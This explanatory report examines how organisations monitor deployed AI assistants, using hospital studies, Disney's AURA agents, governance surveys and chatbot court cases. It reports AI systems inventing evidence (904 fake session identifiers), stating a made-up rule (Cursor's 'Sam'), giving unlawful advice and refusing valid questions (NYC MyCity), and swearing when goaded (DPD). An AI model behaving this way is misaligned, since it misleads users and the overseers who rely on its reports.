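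Only about 5% of users left feedback, and 72.6% of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. The ratings alone would not have shown that the average summary contained more than two unsupported claims. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because a summary can be useful despite a small mistake. Common errors in the pilot included events in the wrong order and confused laboratory values. Stanford's executives saw the pilot's findings before approving the wider release, and a training video told users to verify outputs. The average number of unsupported claims per summary barely changed, from 2.49 in the pilot to 2.33 afterwards.

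Yeh and colleagues describe two defects in Scout found during testing at Duke, while only a limited group had access. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. The team told the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, first in that task and later in Scout's standing instructions for everyone. In May, testers found that Scout could in principle answer without evidence if part of its search failed midway. The team moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every release.

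The Duke team used its live logs to control costs. A task that searched a patient's whole history cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day search, so the team withdrew the one-click option for whole-history searches. But the study did not measure how many of the 80,465 answers were wrong. An earlier trial had found no invented content in 187 claims, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

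In 2024 Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in Kenya, added a button to its patient records that let clinicians ask GPT-4o, now an old model, for advice. Clinicians used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September. The risk was measured only later, when Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of those consultations for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. The physicians judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 (7.8%), and in 67 of these the clinician's final notes reflected it at least partly. Follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm.

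The Penda tool also reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 of the reviewed consultations. However, clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice. The counts of harm depend on reviewers' judgement. One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 concerns rated as major, and in many of those cases the model had failed to correct the clinician's own mistake. Penda could not have learned any of this from usage figures, which rose at most clinics.

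### AI agents that read the logs

A company with millions of records may use AI to read them. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes such a system at Disney, presented in September 2026. Its agents study the software that recommends films and programmes on two streaming platforms, rather than a chat assistant, and try to explain why some recommendations suit viewers badly.

A judge model first rated viewing sessions, marking 19.5% of 96,801 as bad on a family platform and 4.1% of 101,594 on a general one. Kim and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates, because each platform had its own judge instructions and the team revised one set partway through. AURA's agents then sorted the bad sessions into categories, suggested causes and proposed changes to the code. The process cost $349 on one platform and $253 on the other, mostly for the judge. At the same price per item,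 judging all 20,000 of the bank's daily answers would cost roughly $50 to $66 a day.

AURA ranks problems by how many sessions they affect, so a serious but rare problem can rank low. On the general platform, 76 sessions had age-inappropriate suggestions, 1.8% of the bad sessions. A rule that reported only categories above 5% would have left them out, so the team exempted safety problems.

The agents can read Disney's data but not change it, and they write code only in an isolated copy. A named engineer is responsible for every change that goes live and can dismiss any proposal. The engineer also sees the original sessions behind each finding, which matters because the agents can invent evidence. In one early run, they supplied 904 session identifiers that did not exist, alongside real collection names. Ordinary software now removes any identifier that wasn't in the input.

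AURA has not yet been shown to improve recommendations. The team tested two of its proposed fixes for the most common problem, recommendations in the wrong genre, and neither helped. A majority of three AI models agreed with 96.0% of the judge's sampled verdicts on one platform and 87.6% on the other, but the team has not yet run a separate human audit of the diagnoses.

### Monitoring that nobody connected

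An organisation can choose monitoring tools without ever integrating them. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026), also from September, examined three prototypes at the software firm EPAM. One sorts incoming emails, drafts replies and passes some to a person for approval. Its design specified one monitoring tool for live records, one for development and an optional one for alerts, but the developers never integrated any of them.

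The email prototype had tested code for labelling each record, so part of the work looked finished, but nobody had configured the part that sends records anywhere. Nobody had built the planned step of adding reviewers' decisions to the test cases either. The firm's chatbot prototype did export its records. Because both systems were prototypes, the study can't show how common the problem is in live services.

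Grynets and colleagues advise auditors to check the actual connections rather than rely on the design document. At the bank, an auditor could send the assistant a question with a known fault and then ask the duty manager to find it in the log. If she can't, the monitoring doesn't work, regardless of what is written on the approval form.

### Changes that come from outside

A service can change even when the deployer leaves it alone. The provider may replace the model, someone may edit a source document, or different people may start using the service.

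A new model can be more accurate but slower. The UK government's GOV.UK Chat answers questions from official guidance. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two public pilots over 18 months, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. Newer models and the team's improvements raised accuracy from 76% to 90%, according to daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*, but answers took an average of 10.7 seconds, which users found too slow. The team began to explore showing each answer as the model writes it. That would make output checks harder, because people could start reading an answer before all of it had been checked.

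Instructions written for one model may also work poorly with another. In EPAM's email prototype, a small model put one message in the wrong category every time, and two rounds of rewriting the instructions didn't fix it. With the original wording, a larger model categorised the message correctly in all five attempts. One rewrite that helped the smallest model made a mid-sized one perform worse. The bank should retest its standing instructions whenever it changes models, and try another model before spending weeks on the wording.

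Organisations usually retest a system by rerunning it on a set of cases with known answers. Stanford has a set for each of its automations, which are fixed tasks such as finding patients who may be eligible for a transfer. Staff rerun the set whenever a provider updates or retires the model. From time to time, they also fetch some of the same patients' records again and compare them with the copies they fetched first. A difference can mean that the search has broken or that clinicians now document their work differently, even if the model hasn't changed.

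A fixed test set needs maintenance because correct answers change. If the bank raises its overdraft fee from £12 to £15, an old test will fail the assistant for giving the right figure. The owner of the fee schedule should update the test on the same day. Stanford also adds clinicians' verdicts on live outputs to its test sets. A bank that adds cases this way should report the score on the original cases separately, because harder new cases would otherwise make the assistant's performance appear to decline.

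Retesting the old cases won't show that a system's users have changed. At Duke, senior physicians mostly asked Scout for summaries, while registered nurses most often asked it to evaluate something, such as a patient's eligibility. Suppose the bank's assistant gets 1% of fee questions and 4% of payment disputes wrong. If disputes grow from 10% to 40% of its questions, its overall fault rate rises from 1.3% to 2.2%, even though it is no worse at either task. Counting faults by topic would show that the increase came from disputes.

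Gradual release limits how many people a bad change can reach. The bank could send 5% of customers, chosen at random, to the new version and keep the rest on the old one. Because both groups ask their questions in the same week, a fraud wave or a new fee would affect both, so a difference between them would probably come from the new version. If the new version does worse, the bank can roll it back before it reaches the other customers. But the group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. At 1,000 answers a day, an error that affects one answer in 10,000 would appear about once every ten days.

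Duke releases reusable prompts in stages. One person may use a new prompt freely but must check each output. A team of up to about five can share the prompt once more than 85% of its outputs pass for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patients. Sharing it with a larger group requires at least 30 evaluated runs, and general release requires central approval and continuing automated checks. By August 2026, two of 752 saved prompts had received central approval.

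The early threshold is weaker than it looks because it rests on only five cases. Reaching 85% requires all five to pass, but a prompt that fails one time in five would still do so about a third of the time. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

### The privacy of logs

The details that make a log useful can also do harm if they leak. The fictional bank's log would hold account numbers, debts and messages about illness or divorce. It would also show which employee approved each refund, how fast she worked and what she asked the assistant. Duke's users have to acknowledge that the hospital logs their use for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development. A bank should likewise tell staff whether managers can use the log to judge their performance. If staff fear that managers can, some may take their questions to a personal chatbot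 that the bank can't monitor.

The bank can reduce the risk in several ways, but each makes some faults harder to find.

| Method | What the bank keeps | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Conversations with names and numbers masked | Faults in the masked details, such as another customer's account number |
| Short retention | Full conversations for perhaps 90 days | Harm that comes to light later |
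| Aggregate analysis | Counts by topic, version and check result | Individual wrong answers, and faults that fit no existing category |

Redaction can also miss material it should remove. EPAM's email prototype searched drafts for patterns that suggest personal data or forbidden promises. In a test of 29 drafts, the published rates imply that it caught 11 of 16 violations and wrongly blocked 4 of 13 clean drafts. It missed a card number with dots between the digits and mistook a 16-digit order reference for a card number. Grynets and colleagues wrote many of the test drafts to defeat the software, so the rates may differ for real emails. Redaction software that relies on similar patterns would have the same weakness.

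Masking every account number as "XXXX" would also prevent reviewers from seeing that an answer had leaked another customer's number. If the software instead replaces each number with a consistent code, reviewers can see that the account in the answer isn't the customer's own, without learning either number. The bank would have to store the key to the codes separately.

Deleting records early protects people best, but some questions arise late. Penda advertised for its physician reviewers on 30 January 2025, four months after the last consultation in the study. If it had deleted records after 90 days, none would have been left to review. Even if it had kept them for six months, the minimum retention period that the EU AI Act sets for high-risk systems, most records of July's consultations would have been gone by then.

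Aggregate analysis exposes the fewest details. For part of the Duke study, a language model sorted 46,485 distinct prompts by purpose, and the researchers then left the text out of the file they analysed. They found that 40.4% of tasks asked for a summary, but a count like this could not reveal a wrongly added dose. The categories can also be wrong. At Stanford, clinicians agreed with the software's medical category for only 73.5% of the queries they checked.

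The bank could combine the methods by keeping full conversations for 90 days, and after that only the answers that checks or customers had flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. A few named reviewers would have access to the flagged and sampled answers, and the bank could keep the counts and version records indefinitely.

### What published records leave out

Deployers choose what to publish, and an organisation whose assistant failed badly has less reason to write a paper about it. The Duke, Stanford and Disney reports come mainly from people who built or ran the systems, and the GOV.UK figures come from the service's own team. This doesn't make them false, and the Penda study, which Penda staff co-wrote, includes some unflattering results. But even Duke, which describes its system's defects in detail, lacks a complete record of incidents because other work took priority during the launch.

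When nobody notices a fault, its log entry looks ordinary. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* discusses a reported GOV.UK Chat answer that omitted a threshold and didn't ask for the information needed to apply it. Someone who doesn't know the threshold exists has no reason to complain, and a check for unsupported claims won't detect an omission. In a Stanford pilot, physicians found omissions in 25% of 100 AI-written discharge summaries and hallucinations in 2%, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. The physicians could identify the omissions because they knew the patients.

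Few deployments have a comparison group, so it is often unclear whether people would have done better without the AI. Agweyu and colleagues had no comparison group from the same period, and clinicians may have asked for advice mainly in difficult cases. A later Penda deployment had one, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found fewer clinical errors among clinicians who had the tool. After Penda revised the tool and actively encouraged its use, the share of visits that ended with a red rating, the tool's most serious warning, fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

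During a gradual release, a bank could create a comparison group by sending some customers, chosen at random, to clerks instead of the assistant. Reviewers would grade both sets of answers without knowing who or what had written them. If clerks left out the fee exemption in 3% of their answers, the bank would judge the assistant's 2% omission rate differently.

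## Surveys and interviews on what organisations have in place

Surveys and interviews cover many more organisations than deployers' published studies do, including some with poor controls. But respondents may sincerely describe controls that have never been tested. For example, a manager at a bank may say it could shut off its AI assistant within an hour, although nobody there has ever tried.

### What practitioners told NIST

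In April and May 2025, Rao and colleagues at NIST held three workshops with staff from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted the comments and excerpts into six kinds of monitoring.

| Kind of monitoring | What it asks | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of fee answers that are wrong |
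| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Slow replies and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and is its output good? | Whether clerks still read the source passages |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Instructions hidden in an uploaded letter |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether customers know they are dealing with AI |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people broadly? | Whether customers in hardship are getting less help than before |

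A bank that tracks only its fault rate covers just the first row. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, while security got more attention in the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected how people use these systems.

Participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Monitoring is difficult partly because each use needs its own measures, since a fault in an answer about fees has little in common with a fault in marketing text. Under the OCC's framework for examiners, which came out more than a year after the workshops, each bank can still choose its own metrics and thresholds.

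Many participants were also unsure what should happen after monitoring finds something. According to the organisers' notes, one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The bank's ladder of responses would address both concerns if it names a person for each step.

Staff who have an approved AI tool may still use unapproved personal accounts for some questions. Participants also worried about AI features that vendors add to software already in use. If the supplier of a bank's customer-records software adds a "summarise" button overnight, a clerk could reasonably assume the button is approved because the software is.

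One participant expected that people would ignore pop-up requests for feedback, or that only unhappy users would respond. At Stanford's hospitals, history summaries received few ratings and most were positive, so feedback can also be biased towards satisfied users.

The workshops identified problems that practitioners recognise, but can't show how common those problems are. Of the 157 people at the largest workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and only about 42 as deployers or distributors, though people could choose more than one role.

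### Shared controls instead of one set for each use

The MIT Center for Information Systems Research interviewed 48 leaders at 28 organisations around the world for a 2026 study. The researchers concluded that organisations can't keep creating a new set of controls for every AI application, according to MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails*. They recommend focusing on four areas: architecture compliance, innovation management, workforce enablement and supplier governance. For the bank, that could mean making new applications use shared systems, deciding which experiments go ahead, training staff and checking what suppliers' software does.

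This can work alongside approving each use separately, because the bank can still decide whether to permit each use and then apply the controls it has already built for that risk tier.

In its discussion of architecture compliance, the study describes an emerging approach with three separate but connected platforms. The data platform controls access to documents and records. The AI platform is a central place to deploy, test, monitor and track models. The agent platform logs what agents do, limits what they can access and escalates decisions to people.

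The bank can intervene in a different way on each platform. It could stop the refund agent on the agent platform and leave the fee assistant running. If customer records were leaking, it could use the data platform to cut off access for every system at once. If a provider announced that it would retire a model, the bank could check the AI platform's records to see which uses depend on that model.

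The researchers argue that the separation also lets departments build faster, because they can reuse what exists. But a mistake in a shared platform affects everything connected to it. For example, a wrong setting on the data platform could expose customer records to all of the bank's assistants. The platforms also have no effect on applications that bypass them. Interviews with leaders can't establish whether organisations with this design have fewer faults.

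### What three surveys found

ISACA, a professional association that sells AI training and credentials, polled more than 3,400 people worldwide working in fields such as IT audit, cybersecurity and privacy. It released some results in March (ISACA, 2026) and published *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (ISACA, 2026) in May. In a separate commentary on the poll, ISACA called weak operational readiness the real problem.

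Zapier, which sells software for automating office work and controlling AI agents, paid for another survey. *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (Kutch, 2026) reports the answers of 548 US directors, vice-presidents and top executives surveyed in May. All worked at companies that had at least 500 employees and used AI in core work.

IBM, which sells security products, sponsors an annual study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives this year's sample as 602 breached organisations. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports the study's findings on AI governance, which come from 16 countries and regions.

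| Control | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 91% of executives say their companies have AI governance policies | Kutch |
| Written policy | 38% have a formal, comprehensive policy, 30% a limited one and 25% none | ISACA |
| Written policy | 32% have a policy in place, 33% are developing one and 35% have none | ComplexDiscovery |
| Search for unapproved tools | 29% run regular audits | ComplexDiscovery |
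| Human review | 36% say people approve most AI actions beforehand, and 26% say people review a selection afterwards | ISACA |
| Owner | 51% have one dedicated team, and at 41% ownership varies by department | Kutch |
| Shut-off | 12% have a documented process that they test regularly | ISACA |

Companies that have an AI policy don't always enforce it. In the Zapier survey, 80% of executives said their company formally reviews its AI policy on a regular schedule, but 28% said the policy is not consistently enforced.

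An organisation that never audits for unapproved AI tools probably has gaps in its inventory of AI uses. Executives' confidence is a poor substitute for such an audit. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), from a company that sells software for managing logins and access, found that 90% of executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools, yet 52% of employees admitted using AI tools without approval, often through personal accounts. Executives may well know about the tools the company buys but not the ones on employees' phones.

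ISACA's question on human review is the closest of these to output monitoring, though it covers who reviews AI actions and when, but not how many faults they find. The fictional bank would struggle to answer it, because clerks approve refunds above £50 in advance while analysts read a sample of fee answers afterwards. A further 11% of ISACA's respondents said people intervene only when alerted to a possible problem, and 20% didn't know how people oversee AI decisions.

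The results on ownership cover teams and departments, but the bank needs to know which person can suspend the refund agent on a Sunday. Zapier asked executives who gets the blame for a failed workflow, and many gave more than one answer. A central AI team was named by 57%, the people operating the workflow by 51% and whoever built it by 46%. When ISACA asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, the most common answer was the board or executives, at 28%, and 20% didn't know.

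The shut-off figures are the weakest, though many respondents may not have known the answer. In ISACA's poll, 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly, while 39% didn't know whether it had one. If all of that 39% worked at organisations that had a process and tested it regularly, the true figure would be 51%.

ISACA also asked how quickly respondents' organisations could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of all respondents, 56% didn't know, 32% said within an hour and 7% said it would take longer. Among European respondents, ISACA (2026) found that 59% didn't know and 21% said within half an hour. Only 12% of all respondents reported a regularly tested process, so at least 20% expected to halt a system within an hour without reporting such a process.

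It is a serious problem if the duty manager doesn't know how to stop the bank's assistant, but not necessarily a problem if an auditor doesn't.

### Why figures for the same control differ

The share of organisations with a written policy is 91%, 38% or 32%, depending on the survey. Part of the gap comes from wording. ISACA's figure rises to 68% if it includes limited policies, and the Ponemon figure rises to 65% if it includes policies still in development.

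The choice of respondents probably explains much of the remaining difference between the surveys. Zapier surveyed only US companies with at least 500 employees that already used AI in core work, which are more likely than most to have written a policy. It also asked senior people, some of whom may be responsible for that policy. ISACA asked specialists, who may see where their organisation's policy falls short or may not know that it exists. ISACA also counted individual respondents rather than organisations, so its results could include several employees of one large bank.

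The Ponemon sample is harder to interpret. Its organisations had suffered breaches, so they might have worse controls than others, but the researchers thought their selection favoured organisations with mature privacy and security programmes. They did not draw a statistical sample, so the results have no margin of error for organisations in general.

The surveys even differ on the direction of change. In ISACA's poll, the share with a formal, comprehensive policy rose from 28% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, while in the Ponemon study the share with a policy in place fell from 37% to 32%. But the share with no policy also fell in the Ponemon study, from 41% to 35%, because many more organisations were developing one. Ponemon studies different organisations each year, so the fall in the share with a policy doesn't mean that any company abandoned its policy. Even if both samples had been random, a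 five-point fall between two groups of about 600 could be due to chance.

A percentage can also change meaning when its denominator changes. IBM (2025) reported that 34% of organisations with an AI policy regularly audited for unapproved AI. Since 37% had a policy, that was about 13% of the whole sample. ComplexDiscovery reports that the 34% fell to 29% in 2026. If the 29% covers all 602 organisations, the share of organisations running audits more than doubled. If it covers only the 32% with a policy in place, that share fell to about 9%.

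Secondary reports can make survey wording even less clear. ComplexDiscovery reports that 38% of organisations use strict approval processes for AI deployments. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* describes the same 38% as requiring IT approval before deployment. A bank whose risk committee must approve every deployment, without involving the IT department, would meet the first description but not the second.

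Answers to broad survey questions can support very different headlines. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 87% of whom pointed to a gap in approval and control. In Zapier's survey, 49% of executives said their checks were appropriate but could be improved, 46% saw no need for change and 4% said governance was failing them. A writer could accurately report from Zapier's figures either that 95% consider their checks appropriate or that 53% see room for improvement.

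ITWeb's *AI governance fuels boardroom tension* (2026) reports a survey that the polling company Censuswide ran for Veeam, which sells data-protection software. The survey covered 1,000 IT, data and security decision-makers at organisations with more than 500 employees in the UK, Germany, France, the Middle East and Africa. Seventy per cent said automated AI workflows were interacting with sensitive data without full oversight. That 70% would include respondents whose organisations oversee nearly all of their workflows as well as those whose organisations oversee none.

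Vendors benefit when a survey finds a problem that their product addresses, and Zapier's article recommends Zapier software several times. The survey questions therefore deserve a close reading, but the answers are still worth considering. Zapier disclosed its sample and dates, and reported that 46% of respondents were content with their controls, even though that figure doesn't help its sales.

More specific questions would reduce many of these problems. Instead of "Do you have a process for shutting down AI?", which respondents may answer with a guess, researchers could ask "On what date did you last switch off this system in a test, and how many minutes did it take?" Someone could then check the answer against the log.

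### Whether bans reduce risk or hide it

Suppose the bank forbids staff to use public chatbots for work and blocks these chatbots on its network. Critics of such bans argue that employees who find AI useful will keep using it on their own phones, where the bank can't see what they type. Defenders reply that many people will stop, and that a rule can be worth having even if some break it.

In Zapier's survey, 79% of executives said employees bypass or work around governance processes to deploy or change AI workflows faster, which seems to support the critics. That total combines 52% who called the problem widespread with 27% who said it was concentrated in specific teams. It is the share of executives who report some workarounds, not the share of employees who use them. The finding also isn't specific to bans, because it covers employees who skip a review form before changing an approved workflow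 as well as those who use a forbidden chatbot.

Executives at companies with at least 5,000 employees reported workarounds less often (64%) than those at smaller companies (81% to 82%). Kutch suggests that executives at the largest companies can't see what staff are doing. Better enforcement would produce the same difference, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

Managers may also bypass AI governance themselves. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) cites a US report by the consulting firm EY in which 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed its own governance processes to deploy AI faster. *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes survey data in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to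 favour speed over AI security controls.

One possible motive is delay. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one initiative. That is an easy threshold to meet, since any review that stops bad projects would probably also delay something.

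Many users of Anthropic's programming tool turned off some of its permission requests, which supports the critics' view that people get around controls that interrupt them. However, the tool allowed this, whereas an employee getting around a network block has to switch to another device and knowingly break a policy.

Bans can't be the only cause of unapproved AI use, because it also occurs in organisations with no AI policy in place. In the 2026 Ponemon study, 68% of organisations had no such policy and 43% reported a security incident involving unapproved AI. These figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of the organisations were in both groups. ComplexDiscovery compares the 43% with 20% a year earlier, but some of the increase may come from the wording, because IBM described the earlier figure as breaches due to unapproved AI, which is narrower than incidents involving it.

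A ban can reduce risk while hiding some use. Suppose 300 employees put bank information into public chatbots each week from the bank's computers. After the bank blocks the chatbots, 240 stop and 60 continue on their phones. Use has fallen by 80%, but the bank can no longer see the remaining use. The ban still reduces total harm unless each hidden user causes, on average, more than five times as much harm as a visible one did. If 200 people continued instead of 60, the ban would increase total harm once hidden use was more than 1.5 times as harmful.

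Hidden use could be more harmful because the bank wouldn't learn that someone had uploaded a customer list, so it couldn't warn the customers or ask the provider to delete the list. But retyping or photographing a document takes effort, so each person may share less. In the Okta survey, 39% of the employees who used unapproved tools shared confidential company documents with them, or about one in five of all the employees surveyed.

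A ban is easiest to justify where a single mistake would be very damaging and the bank can enforce the rule in software, such as by blocking uploads of confidential files. A narrow ban of this kind leaves staff free to use AI for harmless work, gives careful employees a clear rule and gives managers a fair basis for discipline. A temporary ban can give the bank time to test an approved tool. A ban on all AI use is harder to defend because it takes away benefits from people whose work carried little risk and gives them a reason to use AI on their phones instead.

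Offering an approved assistant alongside the ban should reduce that temptation, though the experience of NIST's participants suggests that some will remain. The bank could measure the effect of a ban by blocking public chatbots at a randomly chosen half of its branches three months before the rest. Network logs alone would make almost any ban look successful, because they miss people who switch to their phones.

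To estimate hidden use, the bank would have to ask staff in a way that protects them. One such method is randomised response, in which each employee privately tosses a coin before answering whether they put customer information into an unapproved AI tool last week. Those who get heads say yes regardless, and the others tell the truth. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff did it, but the bank can't tell which employees they were.

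## Case reports of assistants that gave wrong answers

Surveys record what managers believe about their controls, but when a wrong answer reaches a court, an auditor or a reporter, the documents can show what the assistant wrote, who noticed the error and what the organisation did next. These documents rarely show which control would have caught the error earlier, so the suggestions below about such controls are inferences.

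### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel.

Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction, and learned from staff that the airline didn't allow it. Almost three months after the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept, and the dispute went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

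In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything there.

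The customer claimed negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that the airline owed the customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer had reasonably relied on the chatbot and suffered a loss as a result. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on its website, but didn't explain why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It also cited its contract terms without producing them, so the case doesn't settle whether a clear term would have protected the airline.

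Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each, and by its own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.

A grounding check that compared the reply with the page it linked to could have flagged the contradiction. But the airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the reply may have been a script that an employee wrote. In that case, everyone who asked the same question got the same wrong answer, and one careful reading of the scripts would have been enough to find it.

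### A German clinic and its false specialists

A German court reached a similar view of responsibility in May 2026, in a case about Aesthetify, a medical business that offers treatments such as Botox. Its chatbot answered visitors' questions and booked appointments. On 3 April 2025 the chatbot stated that the company's two managing directors, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training. Two further replies gave them specialist titles that don't exist in Germany. All three replies ended by offering an appointment.

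The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which brought the case and published the judgment, sent a warning letter a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once. Before turning it back on, the company added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from answers. It admitted the mistake but refused to pay the association's costs of €260 or to sign a binding promise not to repeat the mistake.

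In court, Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody controlled its individual answers. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers were the company's own conduct. According to the German law firm Härting, the court reached this conclusion because the company was responsible for the chatbot and had enough influence over it. The judges cited the repair of the chatbot as proof of that influence.

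This still left Aesthetify with good reason to fix the fault, even though it may seem to punish the company for doing so. Leaving the chatbot as it was would have exposed the company to further claims.

The court ordered the company to pay the €260 and the costs of the case, and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June because the court had allowed an appeal. DLA Piper (2026) sees this case and Moffatt's as early signs that judges will apply the same liability standards to chatbots as to static web pages.

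The company said its chatbot drew only on its own web pages and standard answers, which contained no false claim about the directors. That material had at some point correctly described other doctors at the clinic as specialists, and the model may have attached those titles to the wrong people. A few test questions about each doctor's qualifications would probably have exposed the error before launch. Because the later filter relies on pattern rules, it would also block a true statement that another doctor is a "Facharzt" and miss a false one worded differently.

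### New York City's business assistant

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. About six months later, reporters at two newsrooms tested it. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. Days after the first reports, the chatbot was still giving unlawful advice, including that an employer could fire someone for complaining about sexual harassment (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*).

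City officials knew this could happen. The Markup (2024) reported that the commissioner for small business services had mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government."

The city left the chatbot running. It strengthened the disclaimer, improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the topics the chatbot would discuss. Mayor Eric Adams defended this as the normal way to fix problems in new technology. Real users do ask questions that testers miss, but a small group of volunteers who knew they were testing could have found the same faults with much less risk that a shopkeeper would break the law.

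Twenty-one months later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) described a chatbot that often failed to answer. When asked about business rubbish collection, it first replied that its knowledge was limited to city government topics, then gave a detailed answer when asked again. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. In the technology office's own analysis, the chatbot had left unanswered 23 of the 48 questions it should have answered, including who the mayor was. Some of these refusals may have been a side effect of narrowing the chatbot's topics.

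The office and the auditors disagreed about almost every measure of quality. The office claimed accuracy above 95%, which it calculated by dividing by the number of exchanges it had recorded. The auditors divided by the number of questions people asked, which was larger, and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025.

The auditors and the office also calculated very different dissatisfaction rates from the same negative ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported the negative ratings as 71% of all ratings, while the office preferred to report them as about 2% of all questions. Neither figure measures how often the answers were wrong. The office's figure treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, while the auditors' figure may over-represent unhappy users.

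A test before launch, using twenty questions from each agency about its best-known rules and asking each question ten times, would probably have revealed both the chatbot's unlawful advice and its inconsistency. The office did monitor the chatbot every week. Its reports for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers, but the auditors found some simply by repeating questions.

A budget gap led the city to end the service. A member of incoming mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, 22 months after the first reports. Mamdani put its cost at about half a million dollars, close to the nearly $600,000 that the city reportedly spent on building its foundations. Nobody has counted the losses of businesses that followed its advice. City & State's *Mamdani's government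 has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes other uses of AI that the city has continued, such as matching residents' photos to the right service request.

### DPD's swearing and Cursor's invented rule

The parcel firm DPD acted much faster over a fault that did much less harm. Its customer-service chat had included AI for several years. In January 2024 a customer looking for a missing parcel got no useful help from the chatbot, so he tested what else it would do. It swore when he asked it to and wrote a poem about how useless DPD was. HRD's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'* reports that it also advised against using the company. He posted the exchange on 18 January.

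DPD blamed an error that followed a system update the day before. The company immediately disabled the AI component, and Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* notes that this was only part of the chat service. The known harm was embarrassment. A classifier for abusive language would probably have blocked the swearing but might have let the poem through. Rerunning a set of provocative requests after each update could have revealed both problems.

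In April 2025, an assistant called "Sam" was answering support emails for Cursor, an AI programming tool. Users had complained that Cursor logged them out when they switched computers. eWeek quotes Sam's reply that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". No such rule existed, but the error was hard to spot because the answer sounded like a normal company policy.

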